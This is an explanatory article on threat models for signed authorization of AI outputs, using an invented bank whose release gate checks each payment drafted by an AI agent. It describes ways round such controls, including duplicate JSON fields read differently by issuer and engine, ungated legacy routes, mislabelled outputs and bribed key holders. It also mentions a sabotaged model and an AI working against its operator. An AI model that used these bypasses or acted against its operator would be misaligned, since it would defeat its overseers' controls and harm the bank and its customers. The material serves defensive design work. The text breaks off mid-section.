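# Threat models for the cryptographic authorization of AI outputs

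## How signed authorization of AI outputs works

Cryptographic authorization of AI outputs is a security technique for controlling which of an AI system's outputs can take effect in the world. The system that receives an output, such as a payment system or a company database, acts on it only if it comes with a valid signed authorization for that exact output. The model can still compute anything, but an output without this authorization remains data.

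Proposals for signed authorization appeared in 2026, as companies were connecting AI agents (models that run in a loop and operate software tools) to systems that move money and change records. Companies ordinarily connect an agent by giving it a standing credential. A bank, for example, gives the agent's software an access token that works for every payment the software has permission to make. An attacker who takes over the software also gets the token, and an attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice that the agent reads may not need to obtain it. Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, objects that a session-wide "always allow" setting can cover acts the user never saw. Signed authorization replaces the standing permission with permission to release one output to one system in one transaction.

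How much protection signed authorization gives depends on what the attacker can reach. A threat model states what a system protects, which attackers it has to withstand, and what those attackers can and cannot do. It also identifies the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Much of the appeal of signed authorization is that the AI model, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, can be outside the trusted base, at least for the narrow guarantee that an unauthorized output has no effect.

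### The parts

Signed authorization uses standard cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed.

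A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. Certificates can form a chain, with each key signing a certificate for the next, so a verifier that trusts one key can decide whether to trust another it has not encountered before. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores private keys and makes signatures internally, so the software requesting a signature never has access to the key.

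The fullest published specification that puts these parts around an AI system is Authority-Bound Output Release. Campbell (2026), in *Detection and Mitigation of Mythos-Class Frontier Model Capabilities*, divides the installation in two. The compute plane holds the model, its tools, the agent loop and the machines they run on, and the design assumes that an attacker may control all of it. The authority plane holds four things:

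- the root key, which is the operator's long-term signing key and the source of every authorization's validity;
- the issuer, a service that signs authorization records with a key that the root key has certified;
- the release gates, which check each output's authorization and pass the output on or reject it (Campbell calls them enforcement points);
- the audit log.

The model runs only on the compute plane, which never holds the root key; that key stays on a separate authority plane. The compute plane can request records from the authority plane only through one rate-limited interface, and the authority plane opens no connections to the compute plane. If the separation works, an attacker who controls every machine the model runs on still cannot sign anything.

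### One payment from draft to settlement

A bank might use an AI agent to read invoices and draft 5,000 payment instructions an hour. Each instruction needs its own authorization record, a signed statement that permits one output to go to one system in one transaction. The bank makes each record valid for 48 hours so that a payment can wait out a queue or a cut-off time. The root key certifies the issuer's key for 90 days at a time. The permission scope, which is the target systems and kinds of action that a record allows, covers only payments under $10,000 to registered suppliers.

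The bank is invented, but its settings lie within Campbell's ranges. In those ranges, a record is valid for hours to days, the issuer's certificate is valid for months, and there may be thousands of records an hour. At the bank's rate, up to 240,000 records are within their validity period at any moment.

Suppose the agent drafts an instruction to pay $8,400 to a supplier on the register. So far this is only text in the compute plane. The agent's software then sends a request to the issuer. It has to wait until the instruction is finished because the record must contain a hash of it. This means nobody can sign a record for an instruction the agent hasn't written yet.

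The issuer fills in the record, which has 19 fields in Campbell's format. These include the hash, the payment system as the target, the one gate that may accept the record, and a transaction number that the issuer never reuses. Other fields give the start and end of the 48 hours, a purpose from a fixed list, and hashes that identify the approved model and agent software. The record also gives the role as "autonomous", which means that no human operator took part. The issuer signs the whole record and returns it.

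The agent's software then submits the instruction, the record and the issuer's certificate to the gate. The gate stands at the payment system's input because an attacker who controls the compute plane could remove a gate placed at the model's output. The bank has already installed the root's public key in the gate through a separate channel. The gate uses that key to check the certificate, uses the certificate to check the record, and then compares the record with the instruction. These checks are part of a fixed sequence of twelve steps that ends in release. If someone had changed $8,400 to $9,400 along the way, the new amount would still fall within the permission scope, but the hash would no longer match and the gate would reject the instruction. If every check passes, the gate writes an entry in the audit log before releasing the instruction. If it can't write the entry, it blocks the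 payment. Once the instruction is released, the payment system pays the supplier.

The specification's scope field can hold resource constraints, such as the bank's $10,000 limit, but the gate's listed steps compare only the target system and the class of action. For the gate to enforce the limit, the bank must define "payment under $10,000 to a registered supplier" as its own class of action and give the gate a way to recognise such payments. The supplier register then becomes part of the trusted base, because an attacker who can add a name to it can widen the scope without access to a key.

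Campbell has the issuer supply records "on request" but lists no checks for it to make before signing, whereas the gate has twelve steps to follow. In Das's design, a protected component first examines the proposed act, including the agent's identity, where its instructions came from, and the arguments and destination of the call. Only then does it release an authority, which the equivalent of the gate verifies again immediately before the act takes effect. In one of Das's examples, which is close to the bank's case, an agent in a support workflow proposes a customer refund of 500, and the authorization covers that function, customer, amount and purpose. A bank that follows Campbell's specification has to write the issuer's rules itself, because without any rules the issuer will sign whatever the compute plane sends.

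### Where the designs came from

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to invited organisations. An anonymous essay, *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, soon appeared on Futurium, a European Commission website where members of its online communities publish their own posts. The essay argues that restricted access is a policy choice rather than a technical safeguard. It finds the same weakness in contracts with trusted users, filters on finished outputs and human supervision, because none of them controls when an output takes effect. It proposes a "safety fuse" in which outputs are "non-final by default" and an authority plane releases them after checking three credentials.

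Those credentials are a Virtual Identity (VI), which shows that a session is authorized without revealing the user; a Compliance Jurisdiction Token (CJT), which carries the permitted purpose and legal conditions; and an Algorithmic Logic Fingerprint (ALF). In *Solving the Cross-Border Paradox* (2026), a record dated 10 April, Sangam Kumar Das describes the same three credentials and the same division between a computation plane and an authority plane, and claims a pending patent on the framework. Das, an electronics and telecommunications engineer from Balasore, India, is therefore the likely source of the essay's ideas, though this does not prove that Das wrote the essay.

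The two accounts differ on what the fingerprint does. In Das's April record, it works like a file checksum, showing that nobody has altered or swapped the model. In the essay, it verifies the "behavioral logic path" that the model followed while running. Verifying a large model's reasoning path is far harder than computing a checksum, which is routine engineering, and the essay gives no method for it. Campbell's record uses the checksum approach, with hashes of the model and its surrounding software.

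Robert Campbell, an independent researcher in Maryland and a fellow of the British Blockchain Association, posted the preprint on 30 April 2026. He declares no external funding and no conflict of interest. The paper cites the essay, under a different title, as a position paper of the European Commission's Apply AI Alliance, which overstates the official standing of an unsigned post on a community site. Campbell judges that the essay argues for a safety fuse without specifying one. The paper cites nothing under Das's name, but Campbell had read the essay, which is built on Das's vocabulary. The proposals' agreement on two planes and a gate is therefore not independent support for the idea.

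The preprint states that nobody has deployed Campbell's design at production scale and that most organisations lack the infrastructure it needs, including an HSM for the root key and a gate in front of every receiving system. Full adoption would take years. Checking a record and its certificate would add an estimated one to two milliseconds, based on benchmarks of the signature algorithms rather than measurements at a working gate. If this estimate is roughly right, checking the bank's 5,000 instructions would add five to ten seconds of processing an hour, so speed is unlikely to stop a bank from trying the design.

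The journal *Computers* published a revised version of *Detection and Mitigation of Mythos-Class Frontier Model Capabilities* on 22 May, three days after receiving the revision. The journal first put the article online as an early-access abstract, with the full text to follow. The abstract regroups the paper's contributions but keeps Authority-Bound Output Release as a component, built on the same family of federal cryptographic standards, and still describes the work as a reference design rather than a deployed system. Readers cannot tell from the abstract whether the revision changed the record's fields or the gate's steps, so the preprint remains the source for both.

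In August, Das turned to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, with an Internet-Draft dated the 26th, *Hardware-Rooted National Control to Prevent Covert Intelligence Data Export* (Das, 2026). Its September revision is titled *Computation Is Not Authority*. Two companion drafts from September bear on release gates. *A Compromised AI Server Must Not Become a Map of the Enterprise* (Das, 2026) defines an "Output Release Boundary" for assistants with access to a company's mail, code and finance systems. *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026) uses the split between the planes for a political purpose, so that a country or company could rent computing power abroad and keep the power to authorize its effects at home.

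Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and publication carries no IETF endorsement. The standard notice on each draft says that it expires after at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". Das's September drafts expire in March 2027. Unlike Campbell's paper, they have running code. Das describes reference implementations and reports their latency, including a 500-iteration test of a Python version. These tests measured demonstration software on a local machine, so they cannot show how well a gate would resist an attacker.

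Das signs the drafts as an "Independent Inventor" and openly acknowledges having a stake. Das reports international patent applications with about 2,550 claims in total, in fields including telecommunications, satellite positioning and digital currency. Das denies a financial motive and promises free licences for non-commercial public-interest use, with "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms for commercial users. Published applications are not granted patents, but if patents are granted, a commercial bank that built Das's scheme could owe licence fees, and Das has an interest in the IETF adopting it. This interest is a reason to check the drafts' claims about what existing controls fail to do, since those claims are also the case for the invention, but it does not make the technical argument wrong.

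### Permission to release and proof of origin

Several other techniques that attach cryptographic or statistical evidence to AI outputs are easily confused with authorization. A provenance label is signed information about where a piece of content came from and who edited it. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content that a detector can later find. Researchers have also proposed receipts that prove which model produced an output from which input. These techniques all provide evidence of where an output came from, while an authorization record establishes whether the output may take effect now, at a particular destination.

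In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Proving which model ran is verification, while a release gate is enforcement. Ansari also finds that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, removes enforcement that developers built into the model, but that controls in the surrounding platform can survive it. A release gate is one of these platform controls.

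With signed authorization, a payment instruction without a valid record never reaches the payment system, provided that every route to the system runs through a gate. Provenance labels and watermarks don't block anything when they are missing: a photograph without a label still opens, and a reader can still act on a text without a watermark. Authorization also requires more than proof of origin. A flawless receipt could prove that the bank's approved model drafted a payment of $60,000 to an unknown company, and the bank would still want the payment stopped.

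Proof of origin can still be one of the conditions for release. Campbell's record includes a hash of the model, so the gate can refuse an instruction from a version the bank has not approved. Das similarly argues that attestation, which is signed evidence about the hardware and software a system is running, can establish that the environment is acceptable, but that the result should not itself count as permission to release anything.

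## What the gate promises and where it must stand

A release gate gives its operator one narrow guarantee. If the gate releases an output to a receiving system in a transaction, the issuer authorized exactly that release beforehand, and each authorization leads to at most one release. The threat model starts from this guarantee because an attack breaks the gate only if it violates it.

In symbols, let *o* be the output, *t* the target system, *e* the gate and *x* the transaction. For every release:

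> Release(e, o, t, x) at time j ⇒ Authorize(e, o, t, x) at some time i < j, and no gate releases (o, t, x) at any time other than j.

At the bank, *o* is the file with the $8,400 instruction, *t* is the payment system, *e* is the gate at its input, and *x* is the transaction number. If the bank owes the same supplier $8,400 twice, the two files may be identical, but their transaction numbers differ, so each payment needs its own authorization.

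The computer scientist Gavin Lowe gave this kind of guarantee its standard name, injective agreement, in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications* (1997). Lowe's subject was two parties exchanging messages over a network that an attacker controls, and what one party can conclude about the other when it finishes. Here the gate is the party that finishes, and the issuer is the other one. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write Lowe's four main levels as logical formulas, each of which implies the one before it. Applied to the bank, the levels are:

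| Level | What the bank knows when the gate releases a payment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | The issuer has signed something at some time | An attacker attaches an old signature to a new payment |
| Weak agreement | The issuer has signed something for this gate | The amount or the payee differs from what the issuer signed |
| Non-injective agreement | The issuer signed this payment for this gate | The gate releases the payment twice |
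| Injective agreement | The issuer signed this payment for this gate, and the gate releases it only once | The issuer should never have authorized it |

The word "beforehand" needs no separate test. Wilson and colleagues prove that adding a time order to injective agreement changes nothing if the attacker can block messages. Suppose a gate could release a payment before the issuer signed for it. The attacker could then block all traffic just after the release, so that the issuer never signed. The payment would have been released without any authorization, which the guarantee already rules out.

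Software can check whether a protocol meets one of these levels. Tamarin Prover is one such tool, and its manual, *Property Specification*, refers to ready-made templates for Lowe's properties. Campbell gives the gate's steps in pseudocode but no formal proof, so a Tamarin model of the design would be useful and take fairly little work.

Injective agreement doesn't cover whether the payment is wise or harmless. It also doesn't oblige the gate to release anything, so a gate that blocks every payment satisfies the formula. Even a gate that enforces its checks correctly can still allow bad outcomes, as an example from AI tutoring shows. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) built a gate that checks each answer before a student sees it and substitutes a stock reply if the answer gives too much of the solution away. Kadir describes the guarantee as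 one about control flow, meaning that no drafted answer is released without passing the checks. In a test on 599 drafted answers, a majority of a panel of three AI judges flagged 181 without a gate and 14 with a rule-based checker and an AI verifier in place.

### The record and the twelve checks

The four symbols in the formula correspond to four of the 19 fields in Campbell's authorization record. The other 15 connect the record to the root key or add further conditions.

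| Group | Fields | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Hash of the output, target system, gate, transaction number | The *o*, *t*, *e* and *x* of the guarantee |
| Limits | Purpose, permission scope, operator role | The kinds of action allowed, and whether a person took part |
| Configuration | Runtime context | Hashes identifying the model, agent software, tools and isolation settings |
| Time and reuse | Start of validity, end of validity, random number | Refusing stale or repeated records |
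| Place in the chain | Record number, parent record's number, issuer, recipient, recipient's public key | Connecting the record to the issuer's certificate and the root |
| Format | Version, signature algorithm, signature | Reading and verifying the record |

The signature covers every other field, so an attacker can't combine the hash from one record with the target from another. The issuer's certificate has the same format as the record and contains the public key the gate needs to check the issuer's signature. The gate therefore needs only the root's key in advance and never looks up a key in a directory, where an attacker might have swapped it.

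The gate works through its twelve steps in order and rejects the output at the first failure.

| Step | What the gate does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the record and its chain of certificates | Release on a malformed record or one with no certificate |
| 2 | Checks that each record in the chain points to the next | A chain with links missing or spliced in |
| 3 | Verifies the root's signature with the installed key | A chain that starts from the attacker's own root |
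| 4 | Verifies the remaining signatures | Forged or altered records |
| 5 | Checks the validity periods | Use of a record too early or too late |
| 6 | Compares the target, the gate and the class of action | Use of a genuine record at the wrong system or for the wrong kind of action |
| 7 | Compares the model and agent software | Use of a record issued for another configuration |
| 8 | Hashes the output and compares the result with the record | Substitution of a different output |
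| 9 | Looks for the transaction number and random number among those already used | A second release |
| 10 | Checks whether the action needs a human operator | An unattended agent taking an action reserved for people |
| 11 | Writes the decision to the audit log | A release that leaves no trace |
| 12 | Releases the output | |

The formal guarantee depends on steps 1 to 6, 8 and 9. Step 5, the expiry check, is needed because the gate stores used numbers only for a limited time. Without it, an attacker could present an old record again once the gate had deleted the record's numbers. A bank could drop step 10 and still have injective agreement, but it would lose a rule that may matter more to it.

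The listed steps leave two gaps in checking the fields. No step checks the purpose field, so a gate built from them would accept any purpose. Campbell limits purposes to a registered list so that someone who has taken over an issuer can't write technically valid but meaningless ones. Step 7 compares the model's hash and the agent software's version but not the isolation settings, although Campbell's discussion of replay depends on this step to catch a change in them. An extra comparison would easily close each gap.

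A harder problem with step 7 is that an attacker who controls the compute plane might run one model and report the hash of another. Unless protected hardware measures the model, step 7 is better at catching an outdated configuration than a hostile one. The formal guarantee still holds, because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the payment.

### Where to put the gate

An attacker on the compute plane cannot reach a gate at the receiving system's input. But Campbell's threat model also gives the attacker "partial control" over the operator's software that consumes the model's outputs, and that software can be downstream of the gate.

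Suppose the bank's payment system has two parts. An intake service collects instructions from several departments, and a payment engine sends the money. The bank puts its gate in front of the intake service, which an attacker has taken over. The gate checks the $8,400 instruction and releases it. The intake service then changes the account number and passes the instruction on. The formal guarantee still holds, because the gate released exactly what the issuer authorized, but the money goes to the attacker.

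If the bank moves the gate so that it sits between the intake service and the engine, the same change alters the hash and the gate rejects the instruction. The engine, now the only software behind the gate, must be trustworthy. In general, the gate should go after the last component an attacker might control, and everything from there to the irreversible act should be counted as part of the trusted base.

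Campbell specifies that the attacker lacks the root key, physical access to the device that holds it, and the means to break the signature algorithms. He doesn't rule out control of the software between the gate and the payment. The authority plane protects the gates, but no part of the receiving system has similar protection. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's "partial control" does not extend to that software. A bank should write that assumption into its threat model and name the components it covers.

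Adding another gate is possible but awkward. Each record names a single gate, so a bank that wants gates both before and after the intake service needs two records for every payment.

Das uses a similar rule for placement, putting the check for a payment instruction at the "consequence boundary". A payment does its harm on arrival, so the bank's gate belongs at the receiving end. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) deals with sensitive information about a model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which a competitor could use to copy it. The harm there occurs when the information leaves the protected machines, so the gate has to be at the exit. Das allows the gate to be anything from an ordinary software gateway to firmware in the AI chip or dedicated silicon, and notes that moving it closer to the physical exit generally reduces the number of components that must be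 trusted.

### Other routes to the payment system

In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that decides whether each attempt to use a protected resource may go ahead. He set three conditions for the mechanism that implements it. The system must invoke the mechanism on every attempt, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. A release gate is a reference monitor for AI outputs, so the same conditions apply.

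The condition that it must always be invoked exposes a limit in the formula at the start of this section. The formula describes releases by the gate. If the payment system also accepts instructions through an older interface with no gate, an attacker can use that interface to make any number of unauthorized payments, and the formula stays true throughout. What the bank wants is a statement about payments, and for that it needs another condition:

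> Act(t, o, x) ⇒ some gate e released (o, t, x) earlier, and each release leads to at most one act.

With both conditions in place, every payment traces back to its own authorization. The requirement that every route pass through the check is known in security engineering as complete mediation. It depends on network rules, on which credentials still work, and on how the payment system behaves when a connection fails, so signatures can't provide it. For example, an engine that resends a payment because it never received a confirmation can pay twice on one release.

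At the bank, the unguarded route might be the interface that accepts the agent's old access token, a web page where staff upload payment files, a shared folder that the payment system imports every night, or an administrator's console that edits the payment database. The bank has to close each route, put a gate on it, or make it unreachable from the compute plane. The bank may want staff to keep using the upload page without authorization records, but an attacker with a stolen staff password can use it too if they can reach it from the compute plane.

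Kadir assumes complete mediation, meaning that all candidate output reaches the release function, and treats any channel outside it as out of scope. Campbell tries to enforce this with a separate isolation layer. The model's environment has exactly one output channel for each receiving system, and each channel has a gate. Logs and diagnostic output go to the audit store, and the network refuses any connection that the operator hasn't explicitly allowed, including connections inside the organisation. Some of these rules run on machines that the attacker may control, so the bank shouldn't rely on the agent's software to use only the approved channel. It should also configure the payment system to refuse instructions from any other channel.

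Information can get out by many more routes. Das lists memory that the host computer can read, links between chips, transfers to other devices, debugging and diagnostic tools, telemetry, storage and network services. Das considers a design to have failed if equivalent information can get out by any of these routes without the same release decision. Closing them all is difficult, and Das's own demonstration software has no hardware means of doing so. Das concedes that an insider with full administrative rights or physical access to the chips can generally get around the controls.

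A payment gate has an easier task than a system that must keep secrets. An outside observer can learn a secret through a debug port or a pattern of delays, but a payment system acts only on the inputs it reads, and the bank can list those inputs. This is a good reason to limit the guarantee to actions and leave secrecy to other defences.

An attacker can also bypass a gate by mislabelling an output. Das describes a compromised process that marks a sensitive release as ordinary so that it takes the unrestricted, unchecked route. The equivalent at the bank would be a payment file labelled as a report and saved to the shared folder. Das proposes that the protected component decide, or at least recheck, what kind of output it is. Campbell's gate determines the class of action itself in step 6, but only for outputs that reach it.

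Anderson's other conditions affect how the bank builds the gate. Because the gate must resist tampering, it can't just be a module on a server where the attacker may have an account. The requirement that it be completely analyzable is a reason to keep its job small. Engineers can specify and thoroughly test hash comparisons and signature checks, but not a judgment about whether a text is safe. Kadir's gate includes an AI verifier in its trusted base, and that verifier missed 17 of 100 answers that leaked the solution in encoded form. One strength of Campbell's design is that none of its twelve steps uses an AI model.

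### An outsider with a separate model

The attacker may have nothing to do with the bank's AI system. Campbell includes an outsider who runs a capable model beyond the operator's control, and presents the gate as the most direct defence against this attacker at the receiving system's boundary.

If the outsider's model writes a payment instruction and sends it to the bank, the gate rejects it because it has no valid record. The gate doesn't need to detect that an AI wrote the instruction or have any information about the model, and it would reject a human's forgery in the same way.

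But a capable outsider has little reason to submit a payment to the gate. The model could instead look for a flaw in the payment engine, steal an administrator's password, or copy the customer database. None of these involves submitting an output to the gate. In discussing the isolation layer, Campbell acknowledges that data theft, movement between machines and remote control of a compromised machine can all happen without a declared output.

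The acknowledgement weakens the paper's main example. Campbell imagines an attack in mid-2027 on a US federal agency that is replacing its cryptography. Using a freely downloadable model and about $30,000 of computing, the attacker takes eleven days to find and exploit an inconsistency between two of the agency's programs, and could steal credentials from the system that issues its certificates. Campbell calls the scenario illustrative, and it draws on published tests of AI hacking ability against networks without active defenders. He argues that only the release gate and the isolation layer limit the damage where other safeguards fall short.

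Neither the agency's isolation rules nor the gate would do much against the intrusion as he describes it. The attacker's model runs in a rented cloud account, so the agency's rules for its own AI system don't apply to it. The break-in exploits a software flaw and doesn't involve submitting an AI output to a gated system. A gate could help afterwards, if the thief tried to use the stolen credentials to send instructions to a system that requires authorization records. The bank should therefore list "an outsider submits an instruction" among the attacks the gate stops, and "an outsider breaks into the payment system" among those that must be handled by patching, network defences and monitoring.

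### When two programs read one file differently

The inconsistency in Campbell's scenario is that a certificate-checking library and a gateway between two security zones parse the same data differently, turning the same bytes into different values. Release gates are open to the same kind of attack, because a hash identifies bytes, while a payment system acts on the values it parses from them.

Suppose the bank's payment files use JSON, a common text format with named fields. An attacker who controls the agent's software drafts a file in which the "amount" field appears twice, first with 8,400 and then with 60,000. The JSON standard discourages repeated names because programs handle them differently. If the issuer's parser and the gate's parser both keep the first value, the issuer sees an ordinary supplier payment and signs the hash, and the gate places the payment in the $10,000 class. The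 hash matches because nobody has changed the file. All twelve steps succeed, but the payment engine keeps the last value and pays $60,000.

The formal guarantee holds here if *o* means a string of bytes. It protects the bank's money only if *o* means one payment and the issuer, the gate and the engine all read that same payment from the file. The simplest way to achieve this is a strict format that gives each payment exactly one valid encoding, with all three programs rejecting anything else. Using the same parser in all three also helps, provided the bank updates them together. Campbell specifies a single standard encoding for the authorization record but asks only for a "documented format" for the output, which leaves the choice of format to the bank.

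The gate also has to hand over the same bytes it hashed. If it checks a file in a shared folder and the engine opens it later, an attacker can swap the file in between. The gate should keep its own copy and pass that copy to the engine.

Signature checks have failed in this way in practice. *Sign in as anyone* (2025), by Peter Stöckli of GitHub Security Lab, describes a flaw disclosed in March 2025 in ruby-saml, a library for single sign-on. In single sign-on, one service signs a statement of who a user is, and other services rely on it to log the user in. The library checked each document with two different parsers, and an attacker could write a document in which the parsers found different signatures. The library then verified a genuine signature over one part of the document but compared the user's details with a hash from another part that nobody had signed. Anyone with one validly signed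 document from the target organisation could log in there as any user, without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key.

A gate could make the same mistake between steps 4 and 8 if one piece of code verified the record's signature and another reread the record to get the output's hash. The gate should read the record once and take the hash from the bytes whose signature it verified.

Campbell's order of steps creates an avoidable risk. The gate has to parse the payment file to determine the class of action in step 6, but it doesn't compare the file's hash with the record until step 8. An attacker with any valid record for that gate can therefore attach a file that the issuer never saw, built to exploit a bug in the gate's parser. The gate will parse that file before it detects the mismatch. Moving the hash check ahead of step 6 would prevent this with almost no extra work, but the specification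 makes the order mandatory, so a gate that did this would no longer conform.

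## Setting the adversary's strength

The gate's guarantee holds against an attacker who controls the compute plane but not the authority plane. Whether a real attacker could also gain control of the authority plane depends on their skill, money, time and access. A threat model therefore needs a threat level, a stated grade of adversary strength that engineers design a defence to withstand and testers use to judge it. Without one, the bank can't say whether an HSM and a few reliable administrators are enough, because they may be adequate against a criminal gang but far too little against a foreign intelligence service.

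Published threat levels for AI systems measure different things. RAND, a US research non-profit, grades the organisation behind an attack, while Campbell grades the AI that the attacker uses.

### Grading the attacker's organisation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. The report is about the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

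| Level | Typical attacker | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person working for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals working for several months | Up to $1 million |
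| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions on standard operations | 100 specialists working for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable institutions on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so an OC5 operation can do everything that an OC3 operation can. OC3 alone covers criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and RAND rates the feasibility of an OC3 attack for whichever of these is best placed to carry it out. If the bank claims to withstand OC3, it has to withstand a resentful payments administrator who can't hack but has a badge and a password.

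RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Many are purely digital, such as exploiting unpatched software or cracking passwords. Others include bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with a supplier's product, defeating tamper-resistant hardware, and taking a building by force. The experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each operation had a 5% chance of taking over the bank's issuer, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations would succeed is 64%.

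Each capacity level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, the protection that would withstand it. RAND's measures for each security level protect weights, so a bank can't adopt them unchanged for a release gate, which has to work even after an attacker has copied the weights. The capacity levels are easier to reuse. A later RAND report applies the same five to research know-how, which is harder to secure than a file.

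*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary at the top of the scale, OC5. The preliminary version 0.1, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI laboratories to be able to withstand OC5 operations by 2028 or 2029. The standard covers insiders, compromised suppliers and physical intrusion, among other threats. Its measures include a network with no outside connection, buildings that follow US intelligence standards for secret facilities, two-person rules, and pairs of encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The task force leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

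A working payment gate can't follow this plan. The bank could keep the root key's HSM offline, but the issuer has to answer 5,000 requests an hour, and the gate has to feed a payment system that exchanges messages with other banks. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. The issuer and the gate are smaller than a model service and easier to harden, but they also need connections. A bank that includes "OC5" in its threat model is probably promising more protection than it can provide.

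### Grading the attacker's AI

Campbell instead starts from the attacker's tool. He calls an AI system "Mythos-class", after Claude Mythos Preview, if it meets five conditions. One of them concerns the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop.

| Indicator | The system meets it when |
|---|---|
| Capability | It clearly outperforms the previous generation of leading models on hacking tests, or completes a simulated attack that would take human experts tens of hours |
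| Scaffold | The model can use files, the network, code execution and outside services, and can correct itself over many steps |
| Access pattern | People outside a vetted group can use it, because its weights are public, it is on general sale, or someone has stolen access |
| Autonomy depth | It routinely takes tens of steps before any human checkpoint |
| Persistence | It carries information from one session to the next |

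A system can enter the class without changing. For example, a model with restricted access that meets four of the conditions can enter it when an equivalent model with public weights appears. Campbell therefore wants operators to keep checking the indicators instead of classifying a system once.

Read literally, the access condition excludes Claude Mythos Preview as Anthropic released it, since only invited organisations could use it. It would count as Mythos-class once someone stole a login. The requirement that all five conditions hold is a more serious problem. It makes sense for an operator classifying its own AI, but a model that forgets everything between sessions is not Mythos-class, and an attacker using one may still be able to take over the bank's issuer in one long session. The bank should not leave an attacker out of its threat model just because an indicator is missing.

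Campbell places Mythos-class capability in three "regimes." In one, an outsider has a separate model, and the gate rejects the outsider's forged payments but can't prevent break-ins.

Another regime is a compromised supply chain, in which the dangerous capability is already inside the operator's AI system. The system has passed the operator's tests and sends its outputs through the approved channel. A sabotaged model at the bank could draft payments that look ordinary, and the issuer would sign them. Campbell's remedy works mostly after the payments are released. Each record contains hashes of the model and its software, so once the bank learns a version was bad, it can find every payment the gate released using that version. If the bank took a week to discover the problem, it would have up to 840,000 payments to check.

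The remaining regime is misuse of an authorized user's access, either by the user, acting deliberately or under coercion, or by a thief with the user's credentials. Here Campbell relies mainly on continuous monitoring for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared purpose. In this regime and the supply-chain one, the attacker has a normal way of obtaining records.

Campbell excludes harm without an adversary, such as a model that makes things up or drifts from its intended behaviour. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that deliberately works against its operator. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as a kind of insider, though their first version has no measures specific to it. The gate's formal guarantee holds either way, because it allows for a hostile compute plane.

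### What Campbell's attacker can and cannot do

The Mythos-class label describes the attacker's tool. For the gate, Campbell adds a list of what the attacker may control:

- read access to the model's weights and to all the infrastructure that runs the model;
- read and write access to the environment in which the model runs;
- the ability to prompt the model and observe its outputs;
- partial control of the operator's software that receives the outputs.

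The threat model excludes adversaries who have the root key, have physical access to its HSM, or can break either of the two signature algorithms, at their specified strengths, within the deployment's lifetime.

The threat model gives the attacker broad powers. At the bank, the attacker can read all 5,000 instructions an hour, rewrite or delay any of them, copy the records that come back from the issuer, and send the issuer its own requests. But none of these powers requires a powerful AI. A human intruder with an administrator's password for the compute plane would have nearly the same powers, and the gate would treat both alike. The Mythos-class label describes how capable the attacker's software is, but the guarantee depends on where the attacker is. Capability still matters at the boundary, because a more capable attacker is more likely to get from the compute plane into the authority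 plane.

Neither list includes the issuer's key, whose theft Campbell treats separately as a failure with a limited duration. The lists also omit control of a gate, the audit log, the clocks that decide when a record expires, and the people who administer all of these. The bank has to put each of them on one list or the other, because an attacker who controls a gate doesn't need any of the keys.

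The wording of the root key exclusion also leaves a gap, because Campbell assumes only that the attacker does not "possess" the key. An attacker who tricks or bribes the HSM's operators into certifying the attacker's own issuer can sign records for any payment, even though the root key never leaves the device. Campbell's rule that several people must approve each use of the root key reduces this risk. The threat model should specify how many of these people can be dishonest or deceived without defeating the rule.

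### The same gate at OC3 and OC5

Campbell doesn't use RAND's scale, so it is a useful outside test of his exclusions.

| Campbell assumes the attacker lacks | At OC3 | At OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| The root key | Reasonable if no employee can use the key alone and the gang can't recruit enough of the others | Doubtful, since the operation can bribe, blackmail or plant several people, or tamper with the HSM before delivery |
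| Physical access to the HSM | Reasonable only if the bank also keeps its own staff from being alone with the device | Doubtful, since RAND's methods include break-ins and defeating hardware protection |
| The ability to break the signatures | Reasonable | Uncertain, since the attacker's experts are years ahead of public knowledge |

At OC3, the exclusions are assumptions that a well-run bank can support by showing who holds the HSM credentials, what the access logs contain, and how it separates duties. At OC5, the exclusions remove much of what defines the level. The SL5 Standard includes insiders, suppliers and physical intrusion because the most capable institutions use them, and the exclusions rule out the most direct uses of all three against the root key.

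The difference is plain when the bank writes the claim out in full. At OC3 it could read:

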